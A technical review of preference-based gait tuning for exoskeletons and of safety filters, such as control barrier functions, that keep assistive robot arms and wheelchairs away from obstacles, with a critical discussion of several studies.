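CoSpar can't handle six parameters because it updates its estimates for every gait after each answer. With $m$ levels for each of $d$ parameters, there are $m^d$ gaits, and the covariance matrix needs an entry for every pair of gaits. A million gaits would require a trillion entries, or about 8 terabytes of memory. CoSpar was already inconveniently slow with four parameters.

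Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, avoided this by searching one line at a time. Their algorithm, LineCoSpar, takes the gait with the highest estimated utility so far and draws a line through it in a random direction. Moving along the line might lengthen the step, quicken it and tilt the pelvis at once. The algorithm considers only evenly spaced gaits on this line and gaits the wearer has already tried or suggested. It uses Thompson sampling to choose one of these, updates its estimates after the wearer answers and draws a new line.

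By the 30th trial, with ten points on each line, the robot has at most 68 gaits to consider, regardless of the number of parameters.

Searching along random lines saves computation but risks missing good gaits that are far from the current favourite. With two parameters, a random line comes within 30 degrees of any given direction a third of the time. With six, the chance falls to 1.2%, and even 30 random lines have only about a 30% chance of including one that close. The search can still improve indirectly, since a line that points only partly in the right direction may contain a better gait. But if the wearer has two separate groups of favourites, the search may settle on the one it finds first.

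LineCoSpar works best when preferences have a simple structure, for example if people who like short steps also like quick ones. In simulations with random preferences over six parameters, it was choosing good options after about 20 trials. Those preferences were easy to search because the formula that generated them makes utility rise steadily in one direction, with no false peaks. LineCoSpar also kept finding better options on a standard six-parameter test function with several peaks.

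Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton then tried the algorithm on Atalante. After an hour of preparation, each completed 30 trials in about an hour. The algorithm varied step length, duration, width and height, and the pelvis's roll and pitch. The researchers then had each volunteer compare their predicted favourite gait with four random ones, without telling them that the search was over. Four people preferred the predicted favourite every time, one preferred it three times and one only once.

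That makes 20 wins out of 24, or 83%, where chance would give about 12, so LineCoSpar usually finds a gait people like. However, any gait that a person likes better than 83% of the alternatives would do equally well in this test, and a library of a million would contain 170,000 such gaits, so the result doesn't show how close LineCoSpar comes to a person's favourite.

### Finding a favourite or mapping the landscape

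CoSpar and LineCoSpar search for the best gait, so they learn little about the others. A designer may want to know how comfort varies across the whole range, for example to decide which gaits to add to the library. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm for mapping this *preference landscape*.

Instead of trying the gait that might be best, ROIAL tries the one whose feedback should teach it most. It measures this by *information gain*:

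$$I=H(y)-\mathbb E_f\big[H(y\mid f)\big].$$

Here $y$ is the wearer's answer, $f$ is the wearer's true utility for each gait, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if $f$ were known, because the wearer finds the two gaits hard to tell apart.

Suppose the robot can't predict which of two gaits the wearer will prefer, so $H(y)$ is 1 bit. If the robot knows that the gaits' utilities differ by 3 but not which is higher, the wearer will choose the better one 95% of the time, and the answer provides 0.72 bits of information. If the utilities differ by only 0.5, the answer is mostly noise and provides 0.04 bits. Maximizing information gain therefore favours questions that are easy for the wearer to answer.

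ROIAL also asks the wearer to label each gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". A label can supply up to 2 bits, compared with 1 for a comparison, but labels are noisier because the wearer has to remember all the earlier gaits to use them consistently. "Very bad" means that the gait felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat it. ROIAL tries to avoid such gaits by considering only those that satisfy

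$$\hat f(a)+\lambda\,\sigma(a)>b,$$

where $\hat f(a)$ is the gait's estimated utility, $\sigma(a)$ is the standard deviation of that estimate and $b$ is the boundary between "very bad" and "bad". A positive $\lambda$ gives uncertain gaits the benefit of the doubt, while a negative one excludes them.

In simulations, $\lambda=-0.45$ led to fewer very bad gaits than higher values, without making the map less accurate within the acceptable region. Yet Li and colleagues report using $+0.45$, a less cautious value, in the exoskeleton study.

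The study had three non-disabled wearers and 1,750 gaits, which varied in step length, step duration, pelvis roll and pelvis pitch. Each wearer did 30 trials for learning and 10 for checking the map. In the check, most predicted labels were within one category of the wearer's own. This is a weak test, because the researchers left out gaits they expected to be very bad. If a wearer called every remaining gait bad, neutral or good, a program that always predicted "neutral" would never be off by more than one category.

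The maps did show patterns that a search for the best gait would probably have missed. All three wearers strongly disliked the lowest settings of pelvis roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. LineCoSpar's wearers also differed. A measure that rewards static balance predicted all of one wearer's choices in the final comparisons, and a measure that rewards more dynamic walking predicted all of two others'. A library built around one idea of a good gait would therefore suit some people badly.

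The POLAR toolbox includes both kinds of search. In its simulations, looking for the best option concentrated the trials around a peak, while maximizing information gain spread them widely but avoided the worst region. The first strategy is better for someone who wants a comfortable gait today, since the wider search uses up trials on gaits they will never choose. But if a new safety limit later rules out their favourite, the wider search becomes more useful because the robot already has a good idea of what to offer instead.

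### Tuning an exoskeleton's push

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six parameters of a different kind of exoskeleton, which weighs 3.8 kilograms and pushes on the thighs of someone who can already walk. The parameters set the timing and strength of the push at three points in each stride.

*Bayesian optimization* is a general name for searches that use a model of what is known, and how uncertain it is, to choose the next trial. CoSpar is one example. Liu and colleagues' version scores each setting by

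$$m(x)+\sqrt{\beta}\,c(x),$$

where $m(x)$ is its estimated utility and $c(x)$ is the standard deviation. In the earlier example, this score favours the untried 16-centimetre step over the familiar 12-centimetre one whenever $\sqrt\beta$ is above 0.5. In each round, the software uses a larger $\beta$ to pick one setting and a smaller one to pick the other, and the wearer compares the two. Both values of $\beta$ shrink by 1% per round, so the search gradually becomes less adventurous.

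The method also draws 90% of its candidates from around the settings with the highest estimated utility. It draws the rest at random, in case better settings lie elsewhere.

Five able-bodied people who already knew the device, with an average age of 25, completed 20 comparisons at each of three treadmill speeds. A session took about 20 minutes on average. In the check, they preferred the final settings to random ones 90.7% of the time. The difference between this rate and LineCoSpar's 83% doesn't show that one algorithm is better, because the devices, the wearers' experience and the range of random alternatives were all different.

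The researchers also measured physical effort in follow-up tests with only two or three of the participants. On the treadmill, the tuned exoskeleton cut energy use by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with wearing the device switched off, when it only adds weight. Compared with not wearing it at all, the reduction was 8.6% to 13.0%, and on an outdoor route it was 4.5%.

### Searching movements that have no named settings

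A gait has named parameters, but the settings that distinguish one way of handing over a cup from another are harder to list. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, used a neural network to find them. They collected 1,000 handover movements for a JACO arm, each a sequence of 50 positions of its six joints. The network learned to compress each movement from 300 numbers to four, and the robot searched this four-dimensional *representation space*. Users watch three movements at a time and rank them, without ever seeing the four numbers.

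The researchers combined two ways of choosing the movements. An established algorithm called CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the space, moves the distribution towards the ones the user ranks highly, and stretches it in directions that seem promising. Its suggestions improve over time, but they can be so alike that users struggle to rank them. Maximizing information gain produces movements that are easy to tell apart, but it selects ones that the robot expects the user to like equally. These can all be mediocre, so the user sees no progress even when the robot has nearly learned what they want.

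The combined method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many candidates from the cloud, groups them into one cluster for each movement the user will rank, and shows the user the centre of each cluster. The movements therefore improve over time but remain distinct. In tests with simulated users, information gain alone learned preferences better in four or eight dimensions, but CMA-ES-IG was more accurate in 16 or 32. In 32 dimensions, CMA-ES-IG chose a question in 5 milliseconds, while information gain took more than 6 seconds.

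Fourteen university students used the methods to teach the JACO arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and to teach a small tabletop robot to express emotions by moving. They found CMA-ES-IG easier to use than plain CMA-ES and more responsive to their feedback than either alternative, and they ranked it first on average. Dennler and colleagues pooled the results for the two robots, so there is no separate figure for the assistive task. The study measured how people felt about teaching the robot but did not include a blind test of whether it had learned their preferences.

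The students ranked movements by dragging boxes on a screen, which many users of a JACO arm could not easily do. Dennler and colleagues propose studying people with motor impairments next, and ask how the method would work with gaze trackers or sip-and-puff devices. The four exoskeleton studies did not include this group either, since all 17 wearers were able-bodied. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences.

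### What counts as a safe option

Each of these systems limits its search in some way, but the limits mean different things:

| System | What limits the options | What "safe" then means |
|---|---|---|
| CoSpar and LineCoSpar | A library of precomputed gaits | Stable and physically possible in a model |
| ROIAL | Precomputed gaits, minus those the wearer would probably call "very bad" | Possible in a model and probably not strongly disliked |
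| Preference-based Bayesian optimization | Ranges that the researchers chose for each parameter | Within those ranges |
| CMA-ES-IG | A collection of movements that already perform the task | Similar to a movement in the collection |

A gait that works in simulation may not work as well on the hardware. *Feedback Control of an Exoskeleton for Paraplegics* (2018) reports that the Atalante exoskeleton had stable gaits at 0.4 metres per second in simulation, but walked at about 0.1 metres per second in the first experiments. Testing gaits on the hardware gives better evidence, but is practical only for a small library of gaits. At a minute per gait, testing 15 step lengths takes a quarter of an hour, while testing a million gaits would take nearly two years.

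The collection of movements in CMA-ES-IG has a similar weakness. If the robot plays back only recorded movements, designers can test them all beforehand. In most of the simulations, the software replaced each point it selected with the nearest movement in the collection. But a network that generates a new movement halfway between two safe ones could make the arm hit the user's cup.

### Removing unsafe options or learning to avoid them

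When designers can't identify every bad option beforehand, the robot has to learn during the trials which options are safe. *Safe exploration* methods treat any unsafe trial as a catastrophe, so they allow an option only if it is safe even under a pessimistic estimate.

In the fork and glass example, suppose the robot knows that passing 6 centimetres from the glass has a utility of 1, and that anything below 0 is unsafe. With the same Gaussian-process prior as before, it estimates a utility of 0.97 for 7 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 0.61 for 10 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.80. A robot that subtracts two standard deviations gets 0.47 and −0.99, so it may try 7 centimetres but not 10, although 10 is further from the glass. It has to move outwards in small steps, which uses up trials. A robot that *adds* two standard deviations can try 10 centimetres at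 once. But it may also try 2 centimetres, which is just as far from 6 centimetres and has the same estimate and standard deviation.

In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) took an intermediate approach. They added "safe" and "unsafe" labels to LineCoSpar and excluded options in the same way as ROIAL, with an adjustable level of caution. In 50 simulated runs, more caution led to fewer unsafe trials and only slightly slower learning, but the method doesn't guarantee that every trial will be safe. They accepted this because they were tuning a controller for a four-legged robot that already had its own safety filter, and they regarded an "unsafe" label as a sign of undesirable behaviour rather than disaster.

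Other researchers combine safety and preferences differently. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) starts from driving rules written in a formal logic. Its method was significantly safer than general preference-learning methods in two driving scenarios. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns the safety constraints themselves from people's preferences. This could help when nobody can write the constraint down, but the robot has no limit until people have supplied enough examples, some of which must be unsafe.

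For an exoskeleton or a feeding robot, it makes more sense to remove any option that could cause a fall or an injury before the trials, and to learn only about comfort during them. This also has a drawback, since overly strict limits may exclude the gait the wearer would have liked best. But wearers can't reliably judge whether a gait is harming them. Someone with paraplegia may have little or no feeling in their legs, and could rate a gait "good" while a strap was damaging their skin.

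## How are safety limits written down and enforced?

A wearer can't always feel an injury, so someone has to decide in advance how hard an exoskeleton may press. The robot needs this limit as a number, along with a rule for changing any command that would exceed it.

### What the limits cover

Most limits on an assistive robot concern distance, speed, force or joint range. A designer can write each one as a quantity that must not fall below zero. The numbers in these examples are invented:

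| Limit | Example | Quantity that must stay at or above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The fork stays 1 cm from the glass | Distance to the glass − 1 cm |
| Speed | The hand moves at 20 cm/s at most | 20 cm/s − speed |
| Force | The fork presses with 2 newtons at most | 2 N − measured force |
| Joint range | The elbow bends between 10° and 130° | Angle − 10°, and 130° − angle |

Some safety limits are easier to enforce than others. A speed limit can be applied directly to the robot's commands, and a joint-angle limit can be checked with the sensor in each joint. A distance limit depends on how accurately the camera locates an object, such as a glass. A force limit is harder still to enforce, because the same movement of a fork produces no force in mid-air and a large force against a tooth.

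Manufacturers and researchers choose the values of most safety limits. FEAST's designers, for example, fixed a range for each setting. But people differ in how near a robot can come, or how far it can tilt a full cup, before they feel unsafe. A robot could learn these personal limits from demonstrations, and it would be sensible to let what it learns tighten the designer's limits but never loosen them.

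### What ISO 13482 requires

The international safety standard for personal care robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots such as exoskeletons, and robots that carry people. ISO confirmed this edition in 2020, and it was still current in mid-2026, when a second edition was awaiting formal approval.

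The standard makes the manufacturer and supplier responsible for safety. They have to identify the hazards of their robot, estimate the risks, and reduce them to an acceptable level through safe design, protective measures, and instructions for users. The hazards include collisions, awkward postures, and wrong decisions by the robot's software. The standard also sets requirements for the parts of the control system that stop the robot, restrict where it can go, and limit its speed and force.

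Manufacturers do much of the work of choosing numerical limits. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft of the second edition, defines a hazardous speed or force as one that creates an unacceptable risk. A manufacturer needs a risk assessment to turn that definition into centimetres per second or newtons. In the 2014 edition, ISO acknowledged that later editions might need fuller numerical data for different groups, such as children, elderly people and pregnant women. Its examples don't include people with paralysis, whose skin, joints and ability to pull away may differ from those of other users.

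The draft adds a chapter on wearable robots, which covers injuries from assistive forces and from moving a joint beyond its range. It also defines a "low-power" wearable robot as one that the user can overpower. The same exoskeleton could therefore be low-power for one wearer but not for another whose arms are too weak to resist it.

Both editions are for non-medical robots, so an exoskeleton sold as a medical device has to meet other standards. The draft is also mainly about human safety, so under it a fork that knocks over a glass would be a problem chiefly because someone could get hurt.

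### Penalties and hard constraints

Once the designer has chosen a limit, the simplest way to enforce it is to add a *penalty* for breaking it to the robot's cost function. The robot then weighs the penalty against its other goals.

In the fork example, the glass is a circle of radius 4 centimetres centred at (0, 15). With a 1-centimetre margin, the fork's tip has to stay at least 5 centimetres from the centre, so a fork coming straight from the start should stop at (0, 10). Suppose the user asks for the tip to go to (0, 15), and the robot chooses the forward position $y$ that minimizes

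$$(y-15)^2+w\,\max(0,\,y-10)^2.$$

The first term is the squared distance from where the user wants the tip. The second is the penalty for entering the margin, weighted by $w$. The minimum is at $y=10+5/(1+w)$. If $w$ is 4, the tip stops at (0, 11), touching the glass. If $w$ is 99, it stops only half a millimetre inside the margin, but no finite weight keeps it out completely. For a given weight, if the user asks for a position twice as far past the limit, the tip goes twice as far into the margin.

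A *hard constraint* removes the forbidden positions from the robot's options, so the tip stops at (0, 10) however insistent the user is. Obeying the limit can add very little distance. The direct route to either bite of food passes 0.74 centimetres from the glass, which breaks the 1-centimetre limit, but the shortest route that stays at least 1 centimetre away is less than a hundredth of a centimetre longer.

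Penalties remain popular because they always let the robot compute a motion, but that motion can be awkward. In the related method of artificial potential fields, a virtual force pushes the robot away from obstacles, and this force can change so sharply near a boundary that the robot oscillates.

### From a limit on positions to a limit on commands

If the robot's only rule is to keep the fork out of certain positions, the fork may reach the margin moving too fast to stop. The robot also needs a rule that restricts its commands earlier, which a *control barrier function* provides.

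Let $h(x)$ be a function that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it, like the quantities in the table of limits. The rule is that $h$ may fall, but only at a rate proportional to its present value:

$$\dot h\;\ge\;-\gamma\,h(x).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\gamma>0$ is a rate constant the designer chooses. The robot can approach the boundary quickly when it is far away and $h$ is large, but it can't go any closer once it reaches the boundary, where $h$ is zero.

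To see why this keeps the robot safe, multiply $h$ by $e^{\gamma t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\gamma t}h\big)=e^{\gamma t}\big(\dot h+\gamma h\big)\;\ge\;0.$$

The product never decreases, so $h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$. If $h$ starts positive, it can shrink towards zero but never become negative. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, a property called *forward invariance*. The argument also works if a designer replaces $\gamma h$ with another suitable function that is zero at the boundary and increases with $h$.

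The next step is to turn the rule into a restriction on the command $a$. If the hand moves at exactly the velocity that the robot commands, the chain rule gives $\dot h=\nabla h(x)\cdot a$, where the gradient $\nabla h$ points in the direction in which $h$ grows fastest. A safety filter receives a command $a_{\text{in}}$ and finds the closest one that obeys the rule:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a}\;\lVert a-a_{\text{in}}\rVert^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla h(x)\cdot a\ge-\gamma\,h(x).$$

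This is a *quadratic program*, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. With a single limit, there is even a formula for the answer. The permitted velocities lie on one side of a straight line, and the nearest permitted velocity to a forbidden one is directly across that line:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=a_{\text{in}}+\frac{\max\big(0,\;-\gamma h-\nabla h\cdot a_{\text{in}}\big)}{\lVert\nabla h\rVert^{2}}\,\nabla h.$$

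If the incoming command already satisfies the rule, the fraction is zero and the filter leaves the command unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds just enough velocity away from the hazard to satisfy the rule.

A real arm has a limit for each joint and many pairs of surfaces that could collide, so the quadratic program has many restrictions. In *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, Morton and Pavone (2025) ran such a filter about a thousand times a second with more than 400 collision restrictions.

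### The fork approaches the glass

For the fork, $h$ is the distance from the tip to the centre of the glass, minus 5 centimetres. At (0, 9), the tip is 6 centimetres from the centre, so $h$ is 1 centimetre. The gradient points directly away from the glass, towards the user's end of the table. If $\gamma$ is 1 per second, the rule limits the forward speed to 1 centimetre per second. If the user pushes straight ahead at 5 centimetres per second, the fork moves at 1 centimetre per second.

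As the fork advances, $h$ shrinks, which lowers the permitted speed. After one second the tip is at (0, 9.63) and moving at 0.37 centimetres per second, and after three seconds it is at (0, 9.95) and almost stationary. It gets ever closer to (0, 10) without reaching it. The fork doesn't go round the glass, because the filter changes only the part of the command that points towards the hazard, and the user hasn't asked for any sideways movement.

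A push ahead and to the left at the same speed has forward and leftward parts of 3.5 centimetres per second each. The filter cuts the forward part to 1 centimetre per second and leaves the leftward part unchanged, so the fork starts to slide past the glass. Even a straight push would cause some sideways drift if the fork were slightly off-centre, because the gradient would then point slightly to one side.

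The rate constant $\gamma$ determines how close the fork gets to the margin before the filter starts to slow it. At 5 centimetres per second, the filter starts braking 5 centimetres from the margin if $\gamma=1$, and 1 centimetre from it if $\gamma=5$. The larger value lets the user move the fork without interference for longer, but the filter then brakes five times as hard.

### Why blending two safe plans can hit the glass

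Many shared-autonomy systems blend the user's command with the robot's before it reaches the filter, and the blend can be dangerous even when both commands are safe. Suppose the user wants to move the tip to (−7, 15), left of the glass, while the robot proposes (7, 15), to its right. Both positions are 7 centimetres from the centre of the glass, 2 more than the limit requires. If the two commands are weighted equally, the blended target is (0, 15), the centre of the glass.

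This happens because the safe space around an obstacle is not *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two safe points can pass through the obstacle. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, identified a related weakness in the probability models behind blending. Ordinary linear blending follows from a probabilistic account of shared control only if the models of the user and the robot each have a single peak. If someone would be happy to pass the glass on either side, a model of their behaviour should have two peaks, with a low point between them where the glass is.

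Blending velocities can fail too. Suppose the fork is at (0, 9), and one command moves it 5 centimetres per second to the left and 3 forward, while the other moves it 5 to the right and 3 forward. The fork would clear the glass by 1.1 centimetres if it kept following either command alone. The average of the two commands moves it straight ahead at 3 centimetres per second, so it hits the glass in two-thirds of a second.

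Averaging does preserve the barrier condition if both velocities satisfy it at the same state. The condition is linear in the command, so if $\nabla h\cdot a_1$ and $\nabla h\cdot a_2$ are both at least $-\gamma h$, any weighted average of them is too. In this example, both original commands approach the glass too fast to meet the condition. The filter reduces each forward speed to 1 centimetre per second, so the average is also 1 centimetre per second. The averaged command is now safe but still not useful, because the fork heads towards the glass and stalls before reaching it.

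### BarrierIK filters the blended command

Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, put the safety check after the user's and robot's targets are blended. The user specifies where the robot's hand should go, and the robot proposes its own target for grasping an object. The software blends the two targets, giving the robot's a smaller share when they are far apart. It then uses inverse kinematics (the "IK" in BarrierIK), which finds joint angles that bring the hand to a desired position and orientation. The solver looks for angles that bring the hand close to the blended target and also satisfy the barrier condition.

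Checking at this stage protects the whole arm. A filter that checked only the fork's tip could let the elbow knock over a lamp. Guler and colleagues represent each part of the arm and each obstacle as a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends). For each obstacle, they define $h$ as its distance from the nearest part of the arm, minus a margin.

They compared three solvers, all of which try to follow the target smoothly and keep the arm from hitting itself:

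- *N* ignores obstacles in the surroundings.
- *P* adds a penalty for being near an obstacle.
- *B* is BarrierIK, which treats the barrier condition as a hard constraint.

P's penalty for each arm part and obstacle is proportional to $1/(\phi^2+\delta)$, where $\phi$ is the distance between them and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The distance is negative when the two overlap, but squaring removes the sign. As written, the formula therefore gives the same penalty 1 centimetre inside an obstacle as 1 centimetre outside, so after a collision it can push the arm further in. P might have performed better in the comparison with a better-designed penalty.

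The solvers first followed preset paths in two simulated scenes, with 40 trials in each. In one, the hand had to pass through four openings in a shelf-like frame. The path deliberately clipped the edges of the frame, so no solver could follow it exactly and avoid contact. In the other, three cylinders moved to and fro near the hand at up to 2.5 centimetres per second. The averages included:

| Scene | Measure | N | P | B |
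|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | Collisions | 44.1 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Shelf | Distance from the set path | 2.0 cm | 4.9 cm | 4.3 cm |
| Shelf | Joint jerk (rad/s³) | 48.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |
| Moving obstacles | Collisions | 13.4 | 1.55 | 2.05 |
| Moving obstacles | Joint jerk (rad/s³) | 45.6 | 33.6 | 54.5 |

Guler and colleagues report that BarrierIK spent much less time in contact with obstacles than P did in both scenes, and that its contacts were shallower. But it did not eliminate contact, and among the moving obstacles it had slightly more collisions than P. Its motion was also rougher, with 15% more joint jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) than P in the shelf scene and 62% more among the moving obstacles. The researchers note that such motion may be undesirable in contact-sensitive tasks, and putting a fork in someone's mouth is surely such a task.

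### Ten people in virtual reality

Guler and colleagues then asked ten people (average age 27.9) to control a simulated seven-jointed arm in virtual reality. The participants held a controller in each hand and had to put three cubes into a basket without hitting the surrounding clutter. They made five attempts in each of six conditions, using each solver with and without the robot's assistance. An attempt failed if it took more than three minutes, if it exceeded the collision limit, or if a cube fell out of reach.

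About 80% of attempts succeeded in most conditions. Assistance with the penalty solver succeeded less often, and it looked faster because the average time excluded failed attempts. Adding assistance to N or P led to more collisions, as one would expect if blending created unsafe targets. BarrierIK had the fewest collisions of the three assisted conditions, and BarrierIK without assistance had the fewest overall.

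The participants also rated the workload of each condition on a version of NASA-TLX with extra questions about control, assistance and safety. Assisted BarrierIK had the best average, followed by unassisted N, the solver that ignores obstacles. Participants were similarly split in their rankings, with one group favouring the most protective condition and another the least protective.

Neither the pairwise differences between conditions in the combined ratings nor the differences in success rate were statistically significant. Guler and colleagues don't claim significance for the collision counts either, and describe the results as trends. They are less cautious in the abstract, where they report an overall preference for assistance with the filter. The study doesn't establish a benefit, though with ten participants it could have missed a real one. It also used handheld controllers, which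 many people who need an assistive arm couldn't hold, and a virtual arm that couldn't injure anyone.

*A Shared Autonomy Framework for Assisted Teleoperation Using Control Barrier Functions* (Sun, 2025), a master's thesis by one of BarrierIK's developers, raises a more serious doubt about BarrierIK. It compares BarrierIK with three controllers that apply the barrier condition to joint velocities. In simulated runs along preset paths, those three kept roughly 2 to 5 centimetres from every obstacle. BarrierIK collided repeatedly, going 4 to 7 centimetres into obstacles in most runs through a narrow passage and 12 to 14 centimetres in a shelf scene. The collisions usually lasted less than 1% of the run, but a push of 12 centimetres could still break a glass or a person's tooth.

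The comparison used only five runs per scene, and it wasn't neutral because one of the three successful controllers was Sun's own proposal. But the other two also avoided collisions, which suggests that the problem is how BarrierIK applies the barrier condition rather than the condition itself. One of the velocity-based controllers updated only about 20 times a second, and the four people who tried it complained that the arm lagged behind them.

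### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that $h$ never becomes negative assumes that the robot has the correct value of $h$, updates its command continuously, carries it out exactly, and can always find a command that obeys the rule. BarrierIK meets these assumptions only approximately.

Sensing errors reduce the safety margin. If the camera places the glass 1.5 centimetres further away than it is, a fork that keeps 1 centimetre from the estimated position can still hit the glass. Guler and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the solver the obstacles' positions from the simulation. BarrierIK also doesn't estimate how fast obstacles are moving. The researchers say this can make it overly cautious, which is true when an obstacle is moving away, but it isn't cautious enough when one is approaching.

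The barrier condition shows by how much. Suppose that some disturbance, such as a sliding glass or an arm that overshoots its commands, makes $h$ fall faster than the filter expects by up to $d$ centimetres per second. Then

$$\dot h\ge-\gamma h-d,$$

and $h$ can eventually fall to $-d/\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$, an error of 0.5 centimetres per second could bring the fork halfway through its 1-centimetre margin. If the glass slid towards the fork at 2.5 centimetres per second, the top speed of BarrierIK's moving cylinders, the two would collide even though the filter was making the fork retreat.

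Control engineers call this weaker guarantee *input-to-state safety*. The robot may leave the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) designed a filter on this principle and tuned it conservatively, so that humanoid robots would stay within their limits even when their joints didn't follow commands perfectly. They tested it on a real robot as it walked, balanced on one leg and followed a person's remote control. For the fork, the margin should therefore be larger than $d/\gamma$ plus the camera's error.

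Time steps matter because the robot keeps following its last command until the next update. At 50 updates a second and $\gamma=1$, each step can use up only 2% of the remaining distance to the margin. But if the program froze for two seconds while the fork was moving from (0, 9) at 1 centimetre per second, the tip would reach the glass. BarrierIK updated 90 times a second in the virtual-reality study, so slow updates are unlikely to be its main problem. It chooses a change in joint angles instead of a velocity, and a larger problem may be that it uses a straight-line estimate of how that change will affect each distance. Joints rotate, so the true distance follows a curve, and the estimate gets worse as the change gets bigger. The solver also stops when the constraints hold to within a small numerical tolerance. Guler and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the separate time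 steps and the straight-line estimates.

The last assumption is *feasibility*, the existence of a command that satisfies every limit. If the fork can stop instantly and nothing else moves, standing still always satisfies them. A real arm can't stop instantly because it has momentum and limited motor strength. To follow the rule with $\gamma=5$ from a speed of 5 centimetres per second, the fork has to slow down at 25 centimetres per second squared. If its motors can slow it at only 10, it will enter the margin whatever the filter commands. Morton and Pavone similarly note that filters that model only an arm's motion can't account for limits on motor torque.

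Many filters handle infeasibility by adding a *slack variable*, which lets the robot break a limit but imposes a large penalty for doing so. Two of Sun's controllers do this, with a weight of 10,000 on the squared violation. At (0, 9), such a filter would let the fork advance at 1.0004 centimetres per second instead of 1, a negligible difference. But the limit is now a very steep penalty rather than a hard constraint. If two limits conflict, the robot will break at least one, and which one depends on the weights. Sun reports that the slack stayed close to zero in the experiments with one of these controllers, so those tests provide little evidence of what would happen in a real conflict.

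Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, instead keep the robot out of any state from which it can't stay safe. Before the robot starts, their software computes a *robust controlled invariant set*. From every state in this set, at least one permitted command will keep the robot in the set, whatever disturbance occurs within a stated bound. For a fork with limited brakes, the set would exclude any combination of position and speed from which it couldn't stop in time. As the robot runs, the software makes the smallest change to the user's command that keeps the next state in the set. A safe command is therefore available at every step, so the software never needs slack.

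The software divides the space around an obstacle into overlapping convex regions, such as everything to the left of the glass and everything in front of it. It then chooses the region that allows the smallest change to the command. In a simulated task with 66 participants, the method reduced workload and increased trust. A real robot arm using the method avoided collisions under bounded disturbances.

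The guarantee depends on a linear model of the robot's motion and a correct bound on the disturbances. The software computes the sets in advance, which is easier for a fixed workspace than for a dinner table where people move their glasses.

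## What should happen when a safety limit blocks what the user wants?

The safety filter has slowed the fork almost to a standstill 1 centimetre from the glass, and the user is still pushing straight ahead. The robot has obeyed every limit, but both bites of food are still on the table.

Wheelchair users can have the same problem. *Driving Assistance System with Obstacle Avoidance for Electric Wheelchairs* (2024) describes a test at the corner of a wall, with the joystick held forward and to the right throughout. The chair turned left when its sensors detected the wall, followed the joystick again once it had passed the corner, and turned away again when the sensors detected the wall a second time. It avoided a collision, but it kept switching between following the joystick and overriding it.

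### Braking late or adjusting early

A *last-resort* filter leaves the user in full control until the last moment when the robot can still avoid a failure, and then takes over completely. To find that moment, it uses a *safety value*, $V(x)$, which is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. Suppose the fork is moving at 5 centimetres per second towards the limit around the glass, and its motors can slow it by 10 centimetres per second every second. It needs 1.25 centimetres to stop, so when it is 3 centimetres from the limit, its safety value is 1.75 centimetres. When the safety value reaches zero, the filter brakes as hard as it can, whatever the user is doing.

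Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, developed a gentler alternative, which they call a human-centred safety filter. At each step it picks the command closest to the user's that satisfies

$$Q(x,a)\ge\kappa\,V(x).$$

Here $Q(x,a)$ is the safety value if the robot takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The constant $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, limits how much of the safety value a single step can use up. If $\kappa$ is 0.9 and the robot updates 30 times a second, the filter starts to slow the fork 2.9 centimetres from the limit, compared with 1.25 centimetres for the last-resort filter. The filter minimizes only the change to the present command, but it can act early because the safety value depends on what can happen later.

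Nobody can calculate this value exactly for something as complicated as a racing car, so Oh and colleagues trained a neural network in a realistic racing game for more than three weeks to estimate it. The filter has performed well in tests, but because it relies on an estimate, it has not been proven safe.

They then had 83 people drive a simulated car around the Silverstone circuit with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with the human-centred filter, the last-resort filter or no filter, and then another five minutes without help. The researchers told them only that they might receive assistance in the middle session.

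The human-centred filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average change to the driver's input was 40% smaller. Drivers felt more in control with it, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. The number of accidents did not differ significantly between the two filters, so the gentler interventions don't seem to have made driving less safe. The human-centred filter also reduced accidents and raised satisfaction compared with no filter. Drivers without a filter rated their control highest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

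Both filters displayed arrows showing how they had changed the steering and braking. The study therefore compares abrupt corrections with gradual ones, but it does not test how people react to corrections they are not shown.

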